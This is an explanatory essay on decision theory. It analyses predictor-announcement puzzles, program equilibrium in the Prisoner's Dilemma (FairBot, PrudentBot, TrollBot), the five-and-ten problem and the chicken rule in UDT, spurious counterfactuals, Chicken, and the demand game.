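| Cooperate | Cooperate | Announcement: 2 | Silence: 0 | 1 |

You do best by always defecting, which averages 2, while cooperating only when you hear the announcement averages 1.5. But among players who hear the announcement, those who cooperate get 2 and those who defect get 1, so if you looked only at them, you would conclude that cooperating is better.

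Your policy doesn't affect how often X is a CooperateBot, but it does affect which opponent you face when you hear the announcement. If you would cooperate, you hear it only when X is a CooperateBot, and if you would defect, you hear it only when X is a DefectBot. Comparing only the players who heard the announcement therefore leaves out a defector's best result, 3 against a CooperateBot, because Omega says nothing in that case.

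Against a DefectBot, both policies that defect after a silence get you 1, so being willing to cooperate loses you nothing, just as the commenter said. Surprisingly, the loss comes from CooperateBots. Your moves match and you get 2, but you would have got 3 by always defecting. If X is a CooperateBot with probability p, always defecting averages 1 + 2p, and cooperating only when you hear the announcement averages 1 + p. Always defecting is better by p, so the two policies tie only when p is 0, which is Model 1 with v = 1 and a perfect predictor.

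An evidential decision theorist who could bind himself to a policy before Omega spoke would choose to always defect. If he couldn't bind himself, he would cooperate on hearing the announcement, a perfect Omega would know this, and he would average 1.5.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in the evidential blackmail problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent sends it a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. The message explains all this without revealing which case has occurred. Given the message, an agent that pays loses $100 million and an agent that refuses loses $150 million, so an evidential decision theorist pays.

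Before the message, an agent that would pay expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, because it gets the message whenever there is no scandal. An agent that would refuse gets the message only if there is a scandal and expects to lose 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Neither agent changes the chance of a scandal.

In the termite version of this problem, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent called Fiona. If Fiona has termites and has received the letter, she reasons that had she been going to pay, the predictor would have foreseen it and not sent the letter, but she would still have had the termites. Similarly, a player in Model 2 facing a DefectBot can reason that had she been going to cooperate, Omega would have kept quiet and X would still have defected.

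#### If silence ends the game

Model 2 favours defecting because you can still exploit a CooperateBot after a silence. Suppose instead that a silence ends the game and Omega pays you the same amount, w, whatever X is. If you would cooperate on hearing the announcement, you get 2 when X is a CooperateBot and w when it is a DefectBot, for an average of 1 + w/2. If you would defect, you get w when X is a CooperateBot and 1 when it is a DefectBot, for an average of 0.5 + w/2. Cooperating is therefore better by half a point for any value of w.

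So the advice to cooperate when only matching moves are possible can be right even though you don't control X. In this version, your policy determines whether you play against the CooperateBots or the DefectBots, and you would rather play against the CooperateBots. The person who hears the announcement has the same evidence about X in both versions, which differ only in what would have happened if the predictor had stayed silent.

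#### Copies and anticopies

Now return to the version in which you play after a silence, and add a probability q that X is a copy of you and hears whatever you hear. The remaining probability is split equally between the two bots. Your move always matches a copy's, so Omega always makes the announcement when X is a copy. If you always defect, you get 1 against a copy and average 2 against the bots. If you cooperate only on hearing the announcement, you get 2 against a copy and average 1.5 against the bots. The overall averages are

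always defecting: q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

cooperating only when told: 2q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 + 0.5q.

They are equal when 1.5q = 0.5, so cooperating is better when q is more than one third. The commenter was right that the chance of a copy could justify cooperating, but that chance has to be substantial because CooperateBots are a reason to defect.

This threshold agrees with the TDT calculation based on the causal boundary rule, in which you cooperate if, when you choose, you are more than 50% sure that X runs your computation. Suppose q is one third, so each bot also has a probability of one third. You hear the announcement if X is a copy or if X is the bot that makes the move you would make. Hearing it therefore raises the chance that X is a copy to one half.

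Once Omega has told you that your moves are the same, X can't be an "anticopy", which does the opposite of whatever you do. Someone in the thread had suggested that X might be one, which would seem to favour defecting just as the chance of a copy favours cooperating. He withdrew the suggestion after another commenter pointed out that Omega's announcement ruled it out.

The correction also holds in Model 2. When you face an anticopy, Omega is always silent, so you defect under either of the two policies just compared. The anticopy cooperates, and you get 3. Anticopies therefore add the same amount to both averages, and they would matter only to someone deciding what to do after a silence.

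### A CooperateBot that will do what UDT would do

In another discussion, a commenter looking for cases where UDT does worse than CDT proposed a similar announcement about a CooperateBot. You know your opponent always cooperates. Before you play, Omega tells you that your opponent will make the same decision UDT would make on hearing this announcement. The commenter claimed that a UDT agent would have to cooperate to make the statement true, for a payoff of 2. A CDT agent would defect because the opponent cooperates anyway, and would get 3.

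A commenter replied that nobody has to do something just because Omega says they will. If a UDT agent would defect on hearing the announcement, the announcement would be false, and Omega would do something else. So the agent is choosing between a payoff of 2 for cooperating and whatever it would get if Omega did something else, and the problem is incomplete until someone specifies what that is. The commenter thought a UDT agent who had to guess would probably cooperate, to be safe.

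You can complete the problem as in Model 1, with w now the value of the alternative branch. With a perfect predictor, the UDT agent should cooperate if w is less than 2 and defect if it is more. If Omega's silence leaves the agent to play the CooperateBot, she can defect and get 3, so she should be the kind of agent who would defect on hearing the announcement, which means Omega never makes it. If silence means no game and no payoff, she should cooperate.

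This makes the CooperateBot case quite different from the DefectBot case. When the game goes ahead after a silence, falsifying Omega's statement about a CooperateBot gets you 3 instead of 2, while with a DefectBot you get 1 either way. The predictor's mistakes also have opposite effects, since a cooperator gets 0 if Omega wrongly makes the announcement about a DefectBot, but a defector gets 3 if the wrong announcement is about a CooperateBot. At an error rate of 1%, the agent should already defect when w is above about 1.99.

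The commenter then changed the example to remove the alternative branch. The opponent would be a program, BOT, that works out what UDT would do against BOT and makes that move against everyone. UDT cooperates with BOT, so BOT cooperates with everyone, and the commenter said it was just a CooperateBot written in an odd way. His critic answered that if UDT defected, BOT would defect too and both would get 1, so UDT was right to cooperate and get 2.

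A CDT agent gets 3 from the same program because BOT does not consult CDT. Even so, BOT's move depends on what UDT returns, so you have to run UDT to find out what BOT will do. Agent X's move is written on a piece of paper and doesn't depend on UDT in this way, so you only have to read it.

### Programs that read each other's code

An agent that can read its opponent's code can work out whether their moves are connected without an Omega to tell it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied one-shot games between programs that read each other's code before moving. They wanted programs that would cooperate with more than exact copies of themselves but would also be "unexploitable", meaning that they would never cooperate with an opponent that defected against them.

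Their simplest example is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. DefectBot defects whatever code it is given, so if Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. FairBot therefore defects against it.

It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. They do both cooperate, because of Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, if you can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", you can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If it is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate, which makes the statement true. Since this reasoning can itself be proved,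 the statement is provable by Löb's theorem.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste, since it could get 3 by defecting. They introduce PrudentBot to fix this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot passes, although PrudentBot needs an extra axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, to prove it. (To know that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates, you have to know that the system doesn't prove falsehoods.)

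| Program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, defend exploiting a CooperateBot with the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this makes the virus a CooperateBot. You would "cooperate" with it by going out and infecting your friends, but you would rather stay at home, and nobody feels obliged to help the virus spread. They admit that the example is facetious, but use it to argue that you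 can describe many things as cooperating with you if you imagine them doing something worse. The same is true of defecting, as with the piece of paper.

Programs can also predict their opponents by simulation, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish. The ε-grounded FairBot in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. Any chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating anything, so the process ends. Against DefectBot, this program cooperates with probability ε, so its average payoff is 1 − ε instead of 1, a loss of 0.01 per game when ε is 1%. The random cooperation gains nothing from DefectBot, but it allows the program to cooperate with others of its kind.

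#### Could someone reward you for cooperating with a defector?

You might also cooperate with a DefectBot because of how a third agent would treat you. Barasz and colleagues describe such an agent, TrollBot, which cooperates with you if and only if it can prove that you would cooperate with DefectBot. A program that provably cooperates with DefectBot and defects against everyone else gets 0 from each DefectBot and 3 from each TrollBot. A program that always defects gets 1 from each. The first program does better overall if it meets TrollBots more than half as often as it meets DefectBots.

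TrollBot illustrates a general obstacle to finding a best program. All four programs in the table belong to a class whose members choose their moves based only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave. If two programs in this class ever behave differently against a member of it, some other member cooperates with one and defects against the other. So you can always invent an opponent that punishes a sensible choice. Barasz and colleagues don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they do expect agents that ignore their opponents and agents that respond to predictions about their opponents. PrudentBot, which responds to such predictions, defects against you if you cooperate with DefectBot.

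Even without trolls, a program that defects against DefectBot can miss a chance to cooperate. WaitFairBot is a version of FairBot whose willingness to cooperate shows up only after a certain depth of reasoning, which its designer can set as high as they like. Any program in the same class that defects against DefectBot decides to do so at some finite depth. If WaitFairBot's depth is greater, the other program can't distinguish it from DefectBot in time, so it defects. This is a reason to look carefully before deciding that an opponent is a DefectBot, but it doesn't support cooperating with a piece of paper, which you can read in a second.

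*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence on how third parties treat people who are generous to defectors. In its tournament, one player reads the other's strategy, written in plain English, and then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. A language model worked out what each of nine strategies would do to the others. All seven strategies that took the other player's text into account kept everything when they met the strategy that never shares. Only the strategy that always shares gave it anything, and that strategy finished eighth, ahead of only the one that never shares.

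One of the nine, the "cooperation coalition", also refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters. Glass proves that when a strategy like this is present, an unconditional sharer earns strictly less than conditional cooperators who share with one another and with it. Unlike TrollBot, none of the nine rewards generosity to a defector. But the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, and you can't infer from nine strategies written for one tournament how common a TrollBot would be elsewhere.

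## Choosing the move the predictor has ruled out

The programs in these games learn about their opponents, but Omega's announcement is also about your own move. That is why one commenter warned that cooperating with the paper would be "playing chicken with Omega", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Cooperating would make a truthful announcement false, so you would be heading for a contradiction and expecting something else to give way first.

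You play chicken with a predictor when you make the move that its statement, combined with what you already know, rules out. Someone asked why this describes cooperating better than defecting. The word on the paper is "Defect", so if you defect, your move matches X's and the announcement is true. Defecting would be playing chicken if the word were "Cooperate", or if Omega had announced that you and the piece of paper would make different moves. If you don't know what X is, you can't tell which move would make the announcement false, so you can't set out to do it.

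### Can you weigh a move that you know you won't make?

To work out what you would get by cooperating, you have to suppose that you cooperate. But you also believe that X defects and that your moves match. These can't all be true, so you have to drop one of your beliefs. If you drop the belief that X defects, X cooperates too and you get 2. If you drop the belief that your moves match, you get 0. If you keep both, you are reasoning from a contradiction and can conclude that you get any amount.

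Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty with Drescher's digit of pi. He admits in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* that the simulator's output is just as constant as the digit, and that changing either makes the model equally inconsistent. Logic alone is therefore not enough to decide which one to hold fixed.

One reply in the thread was that you can always ask what would happen if you cooperated and what would happen if you defected, even if you know that you will defect. This is true of most decisions. You can work out what would happen if you stepped in front of a bus, though you are certain you won't, by thinking about the bus and ignoring your forecast of your own behaviour. To treat Agent X the same way, you have to ignore the announcement, since it is a forecast of your behaviour once you have read the paper. You are then playing against a DefectBot, and cooperating gets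 you 0.

The same reply compares this to choosing the Nth digit of pi, which you can't do even if Omega says that your answer will match it. Suppose you want the digit to be 9, so you answer 9. Omega can truthfully announce a match only if the digit is 9, which is the case for about one N in ten. Players who answer 9 and hear the announcement always find that the digit is 9, but their answer only affected which games include the announcement, not the digit itself.

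The commenter used this comparison to argue that a decision can't make your own situation unreal. The comparison supports only part of that claim. Your answer doesn't affect the digit, just as your move doesn't affect the paper, but your answer does affect whether Omega can speak truthfully.

The comparison is also easier than the puzzle, because you don't know the Nth digit, so any of the ten answers might match it. The two cases would be alike only if Omega picked a digit you know, such as the first one after the decimal point. Omega would then be telling you that you were about to answer 1, and you could still answer 2.

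In another of Yudkowsky's examples, you can't settle on any answer. You have to pick red or green, and you learn that a simulation of you, which had the same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour you pick, you infer that the simulation picked it too, so the other colour was right. Yudkowsky thinks this problem is unsolvable and should be, though the details depend on how the simulator decided what to tell you. The case of Agent X is easier because you can settle on defecting. If you defect, the announcement is true, X has defected, and you have no reason to wish you had cooperated with it.

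#### Acts that the laws and the past exclude

Philosophers have a similar problem with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true and you are going to defect, then your cooperating would contradict either the laws or the past, without any help from Omega. Arif Ahmed built a bet on this. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. You have to take one of these bets:

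| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Bet 2** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect the past, and Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so under CDT you take Bet 1. But P is false whenever you take Bet 1, so you are certain to lose $1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1.

As with the matching moves, only two of the four outcomes can occur. But here you don't know whether P is true, so both are still open to you. Everyone who takes Bet 2 wins a dollar, with no offsetting loss in another branch where a predictor says nothing. This makes the bet a stronger argument against CDT than Agent X is. However, if you could look P up beforehand and found that it was false, you would be in the position of someone who has read the paper. You would know that you were going to take Bet 1, and you could calculate that Bet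 2 would win $1 or lose $10, depending on which of your beliefs you dropped.

Adam Elga has shown that this difficulty goes beyond the usual versions of CDT. Suppose you care only about speaking the truth and are confident of some deterministic theory. If someone asks whether the theory is true, it seems you should say yes. Causal theorists also think you should take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's. Elga proved that no decision theory can require both choices if it evaluates your options by supposing each in turn.

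Melissa Fusco defends CDT by treating the laws of nature as a kind of predictor. She points out that under CDT an option's expected value can change as you become more confident that you will choose it. Dmitri Gallow proposes a reading of counterfactuals on which, if you had chosen differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been the same. This lets a causal theorist hold both fixed, as she wants to. But under determinism no possible world fits that description, so you can't picture the alternative as a single complete way things might have gone.

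### The five-and-ten problem

Mathematicians often reason from assumptions that they can't yet prove or refute. *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* gives the example of the Taniyama conjecture, which mathematicians knew to imply Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true. "If 2 = 1, then Fermat's Last Theorem is true" is an equally valid implication, but a useless one, because everything follows from 2 = 1. An agent that chooses by proving what follows from each of its options must avoid relying on useless implications like this one.

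Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The world is a computer program U, the agent is a program A inside it, and A has the source code of both. For each action a, A tries to prove a statement of the form "if A takes a, then U returns u". It then takes the action with the highest u. In logic, however, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If A never takes a, then "if A takes a, U returns a million" and "if A takes a, U returns zero" are both true.

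In the five-and-ten problem, an agent A can take $5 or $10 and receives the amount it takes. It should take the $10, and there are short proofs that taking $5 pays $5 and that taking $10 pays $10. But suppose A first finds a proof that taking $10 pays $0. It will take the $5, and because it doesn't take the $10, the statement that misled it, "if A takes $10, it gets $0", is vacuously true.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how such a proof can arise. The agent works in Peano Arithmetic, and the argument depends on Löb's theorem, which also made the two FairBots cooperate:

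1. Suppose there is a proof that A takes $5.
2. Then there is also a proof that A does not take $10, and therefore a proof that if A takes $10, it gets 0.
3. A finds this proof before it finds the one that says $10 pays 10. It also finds the proof that $5 pays 5.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, A takes $5.

Peano Arithmetic can formalize this argument, so it proves that if "A takes $5" is provable, then A takes $5. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that A takes $5. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, A does take the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, and A has not miscalculated. Benson-Tilsen calls the implication about the $10 a spurious counterfactual because it is true only by accident, not because of what would happen to an agent that took the $10.

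The third step works only if A knows the order in which it searches for proofs and that order puts the spurious proof ahead of the genuine one. If the step always worked, you could swap the two actions and also prove that A takes $10, which would be a contradiction. So A goes wrong because it knows too much about its own proof search.

Someone outside the agent can also impose a bad search order. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that accepts a proof as input and checks that it is valid. If the proof shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious proof searcher can supply a valid but spurious proof, and the agent will act on it.

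### The chicken rule

Slepnev's agent avoids the problem by using a rule that Benson-Tilsen attributes to Vladimir Nesov. A comment under Slepnev's post gives an earlier wording from April of that year: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The agent has a formal system S, such as Peano Arithmetic, and an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement has a proof in S. (No ordinary program could do this for every statement, since it might search for ever without learning that there was no proof.) The algorithm is as follows:

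1. If S proves that A does not take some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U pays u". If there is no such payoff for some action, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe. If S is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never has to carry out the threat. Suppose S proved that A does not take the $10. The oracle would report the proof, and A would take the $10 at once, making the proven statement false. A sound S therefore has no such proof, and A goes on to step 2. S also can't prove which action A takes, because a proof that A takes the $5 would also show that A does not take the $10.

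The rule also prevents spurious payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from the world's source code that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. Suppose S also proved that taking one box pays $42. A single action can't have two payoffs, so S would prove that A doesn't take one box, and the rule would then make A take one box. This is impossible if S is sound. A therefore finds only the genuine payoffs and takes one box.

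The agent can't complete this argument itself, because the argument assumes that S is sound and S can't prove its own soundness. An outside observer who trusts S can use a stronger system to prove that the agent takes one box. Determinism still holds, and there is a fact about what the agent will do, but the system the agent uses to decide can't prove it.

#### Doing without the oracle

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Vladimir Nesov gives a version for an agent with limited time. Suppose you know that the genuine payoff statements all have proofs no longer than L. An agent that searches proofs in order of length will find them all by the time it reaches L. If it also found a proof of a spurious payoff for some action by then, it could combine that with the proof of the genuine payoff to prove that it won't take the action. The combined proof would be only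 a little longer than 2L. So before looking for payoffs, the agent checks every proof up to roughly that length and does the opposite of any prediction it finds about its own action. If the proof system is sound, it will contain no such prediction within the limit, and therefore no spurious payoffs for the agent to find. The drawback is that you have to know L in advance.

To cooperate with a copy, the agent needs a proof that if it cooperates, the copy cooperates, and the rule allows this. The rule only prevents the agent from proving outright that it will cooperate. Nesov suggests in a comment that controlling an event may mean that you can predict it only by assuming that you act in a particular way. On this account, you control an exact copy's move but not Agent X's, which you can predict without assuming anything about what you do.

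Nesov also considers using the rule on someone else's decision. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is weak and the agent is powerful enough to work out in advance what the predictor will predict. The agent then seems bound to take both boxes whatever the prediction is, so the predictor expects this and leaves box B empty. Nesov tentatively suggests that the agent take both boxes if it proves, within a small number of steps, that the predictor expects it to take one. If the predictor predicts one-boxing only when it has proved that the agent will one-box, the agent could not work out the prediction in those steps, which might lead to one-boxing that the predictor correctly predicts. Wei Dai objected that the agent cannot know which parts of the world it should make unpredictable, and he and Slepnev could not see how the agent would fail to find the proof. Nesov lists a formal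 proof that the remedy works among his open problems.

#### Letting the agent slip

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested another way to keep every action possible, which is to assume that each agent has a small chance of being a program that acts at random. No action then has a probability of 0, so you can calculate what happens when the agent takes an unlikely one.

Slepnev objected that in Newcomb's problem the world program runs the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. If the two runs slip together, one-boxing coincides with a full box. If they slip independently, an agent that normally takes both boxes will nearly always find the box empty on the rare occasions when it takes only one, because the predictor expected it to take both. So you still have to decide which parts of the world vary with your action, even though the slips were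 meant to settle that.

The suggestion gives you no reason to cooperate with the piece of paper. If you occasionally cooperate by accident and Omega foresees this, it never makes the announcement on those occasions. If Omega doesn't foresee it, you cooperate with a defector and get 0. You don't get the 2 in either case.

### Is playing chicken the only way?

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for one class of agents, only a search order equivalent to the chicken rule guarantees the best result. The world is a fixed program that the agent knows, and the agent has finitely many actions. The payoff depends only on the action, not on how the agent arrived at it. For every action, the true statement about its payoff has a proof in Peano Arithmetic, which is sound. For each action, the agent uses an oracle to go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one for which "if I take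 this action, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

The theorem is that you can predict this agent's choice if you know each action's true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for it, because the agent always stores one of the two. If it stores a payoff other than the true one, there must be a proof that it doesn't take the action. Every payoff for that action is then provable, so the agent stores the first one it tries.

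These are the results for the five-and-ten problem:

| First payoff tried for $5 | First payoff tried for $10 | Higher-numbered action | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Either | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 0 | 0 | $5 | $5 |
| Infinity | Infinity | Either | $10 |

In the second row, the agent gets the right answer for a bad reason. If there is a proof that it doesn't take the $5, it stores 0 for the $5 and then takes the $10, even if it has also stored 0 for the $10. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. In the third row, the same reasoning applies with the actions swapped, and the agent loses $5 because of how its options are numbered.

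"Infinity" in the last row is a symbol that ranks above every real payoff. If Peano Arithmetic proved that the agent did not take some action, the agent would store infinity for that action. It would then take an action with infinity stored, which means taking an action it was proved not to take. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, so a sound system never proves that the agent won't take an action, and the agent stores only true payoffs. Benson-Tilsen shows that trying infinity first for every action, or the highest possible payoff if there is one, is the only order that guarantees the best action whatever the true payoffs are.

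This doesn't show that every good agent must play chicken. When payoffs depend only on actions, the agent could correctly evaluate each action by working out what payoff some other program would get for taking it, without reasoning about itself. Benson-Tilsen sets this option aside because the model is meant for studying agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves, and such agents must reason about what follows from their own output. Benson-Tilsen describes the result as "some small evidence" that these agents may have to limit their knowledge of themselves.

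### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own source code would keep the rule or delete it.

The rule is harder to apply if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. The spurious counterfactual then becomes the problem of conditioning on an event with probability 0, which is also why EDT fails once you have read the paper. Benson-Tilsen notes that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, telling the agent to take any action it gives probability 0 may only make that action's probability infinitesimal. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses a form of the five-and-ten problem for agents that learn such probabilities. These agents never observe the result of an action they don't take, so experience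 may not correct a mistaken belief about it.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious counterfactuals can return through something that accompanies the action. Suppose an agent is going to take $5, and a perfect predictor expects this. The agent might prove from brain scans and the predictor's design that the predictor expects $5, without first proving anything about its own choice. It can also prove that if it takes $10, the predictor expects $10. If the agent assumes that it takes $10, it can therefore prove that the predictor expects both amounts, and from this contradiction it can derive any payoff for taking $10. According to the post, the rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent has proved something only about the predictor.

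This objection doesn't work against Slepnev's agent. If S proves both of those statements, it also proves that the agent does not take the $10. The oracle covers everything S proves, so the agent takes the $10 and S is unsound. The objection does apply to an agent that searches less thoroughly when checking the rule than when calculating payoffs, or that uses the brain scans for only one of these. The post is also right to complain more generally that the rule removes one kind of contradiction without specifying how to construct counterfactuals.

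You can see the effect of this in a variant of the five-and-ten problem. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 0 if there is a proof that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. A sound system has no such proof, so action 1 would in fact pay 10. But an agent that uses the rule with Peano Arithmetic can show, again by Löb's theorem, that it would take action 1 only if the rule made it do so. The rule would do that only if there were a proof that the agent won't take action 1, so the agent calculates that action 1 pays 0 and takes action 2. It has evaluated action 1 by considering a world in which its own proof system proved something false.

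The rule can also interfere with cooperation. The order in which a single agent checks cooperating and defecting in step 1 doesn't matter, since neither check succeeds if the system is sound. But suppose two otherwise identical agents check them in opposite orders. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so neither agent can rule out that everything is provable. If everything were provable, each agent would take whichever action it checked first, so one would cooperate and the other would defect. The agents therefore can't prove that their moves always match, so they can't use the usual argument for cooperating with a copy.

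### Making the announcement to an agent with the rule

Playing chicken with Omega means making a predictor's statement false, while playing chicken with the universe means being ready to make your own proof system's theorems false. The two coincide when an agent with the chicken rule plays against the piece of paper and believes Omega. Let A be the agent's move and X its opponent's, and suppose the agent adds two premises to S: A = X, because Omega announced it, and X = D, because the agent has read the paper.

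1. From A = X and X = D, S proves that A = D.
2. S therefore proves that A is not C.
3. By the first step of its algorithm, the agent plays C.
4. X is D, so the moves differ and the premise A = X is false.

The agent cooperates without looking at the payoffs. If it had calculated them, it would have found a proof for each side of the argument in the thread. One proof shows that if the agent cooperates, it gets 2 because the moves match and X cooperates too, while the other shows that if the agent cooperates, it gets 0 because X defects. Both implications follow from the premises, and together they show that the agent won't cooperate.

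A truthful predictor foresees this and can't make the announcement to such an agent. Nor can it announce that the moves will differ, and changing the word on the paper doesn't help:

| X's known move | Omega's statement | What the agent proves it won't do | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Same | Cooperate | Cooperates |
| D | Different | Defect | Defects |
| C | Same | Defect | Defects |
| C | Different | Cooperate | Cooperates |

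The statement is false in every row. Nesov makes the related point that when agents use this method against other agents' predictions, those predictions may become impossible to make rather than wrong. Omega can still know what the agent will do, and could tell someone else, but it can't truthfully tell the agent anything that, together with the word on the paper, settles the agent's move.

The rule was harmless in Slepnev's model because S was sound whatever the agent did. The announcement, however, is true only if the agent goes on to defect. Once the agent adds it to S as a premise, the soundness of S depends on the agent's next move, and the agent makes S unsound by cooperating.

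Without the chicken rule, the move chosen by an agent that accepted both premises would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs. It could prove that cooperating yields 0, 2 or 100. If it found the proof of 0 first, it would defect, and the announcement would be true. If it found the proof of 100 first, it would cooperate and the announcement would be false, so Omega could make the announcement only to the first agent.

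If an agent with the rule leaves the announcement out of S, it proves that cooperating with the paper yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so it defects and its move matches X's. Omega can therefore truthfully make the announcement only to an agent that doesn't use it as a premise.

The agent can also use the announcement by putting Omega into the world program instead of taking the announcement as a premise. The result is Model 1 with a perfect predictor. S can then prove that being disposed to defect yields a payoff of 1 and that being disposed to cooperate yields a payoff of v, the value of the alternative branch. Neither proof depends on what the agent actually does, so nothing triggers the chicken rule. If v is more than 1, the agent is willing to make Omega's statement false because the payoff is higher. An agent that took the announcement as a premise would cooperate even if v were 0.

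## When the payoffs are those of Chicken

An agent with the chicken rule can end up cooperating with the paper without looking at its payoffs. In some games, though, the payoffs alone are a good enough reason to cooperate with a known defector. "Never cooperate with a DefectBot" is sound advice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it fails in Chicken, the game of the two drivers. (Playing chicken with a predictor, by making its statement false, is a different thing and can happen in any game.)

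In Chicken, you can swerve or drive straight on. You do best if you go straight and the other driver swerves, and worst if you both go straight and crash. These are your payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in one version of Chicken:

| Your move | Dilemma: other cooperates | Dilemma: other defects | Chicken: other swerves | Chicken: other goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield (cooperate or swerve) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
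| Hold out (defect or go straight) | 3 | 1 | 1 | −10 |

In both games, your best result is to hold out against someone who yields, and two players who yield do better than two who hold out. Your worst result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to yield to someone who holds out, whereas in Chicken it is for both of you to hold out. If Agent X were a piece of paper with "Straight" written on it, taped to the wheel of the oncoming car, you would swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. You would do this under CDT, since swerving causes the better result.

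A commenter on Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) thought it obvious that any sane decision theory would swerve against a rock labelled "straight", and concluded that the rock would do better against an ideal theory than the theory does against itself. Suppose the ideal theory led to a single outcome in every game. Two followers playing Chicken would be in identical positions, so the outcome would have to treat them alike. They might flip a shared coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 0 with the payoffs above. A rock playing against one of them would get 1, because the follower would swerve. Making the theory cleverer would not remove the rock's advantage.

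### The demand game

Vladimir Slepnev, who designed the agent with the halting oracle, described a game in which a person rather than a rock wins. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a human plays against a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

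The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works but has heard that it predicts very well. The agent will foresee whatever number the human writes and choose the best reply to it. So the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

The payoffs don't determine who should get the $9. If the two numbers add up to exactly 10, neither player can gain by changing their own number alone, whether the numbers are 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. The human gets the larger share because the agent treats the human's number as fixed and the human doesn't do the same for the agent's. Writing 10 would be pointless for the human, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so would have no reason to keep the total at 10 or below. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent.

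*Another attempt to explain UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2010) had already listed this among the open problems of decision theory as "the stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligences could presumably agree on $5 each, yet a human could demand $9 from either of them. Vladimir Nesov replied that this was unsurprising, because the problem stipulates that the weak player is a "$9 rock". On this view the human is another Agent X, with a 9 on the paper, and the agent can only make the best reply.

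Thirteen years later, Wei Dai replied to Nesov that the human, who is the weak player, is not a rock, because the human's demand for $9 comes from reasoning about the opponent. The human works out that the agent will simulate the human, accept the result as a fact and respond to it. Against an opponent that didn't do this, the same reasoning might lead the human to demand a different amount.

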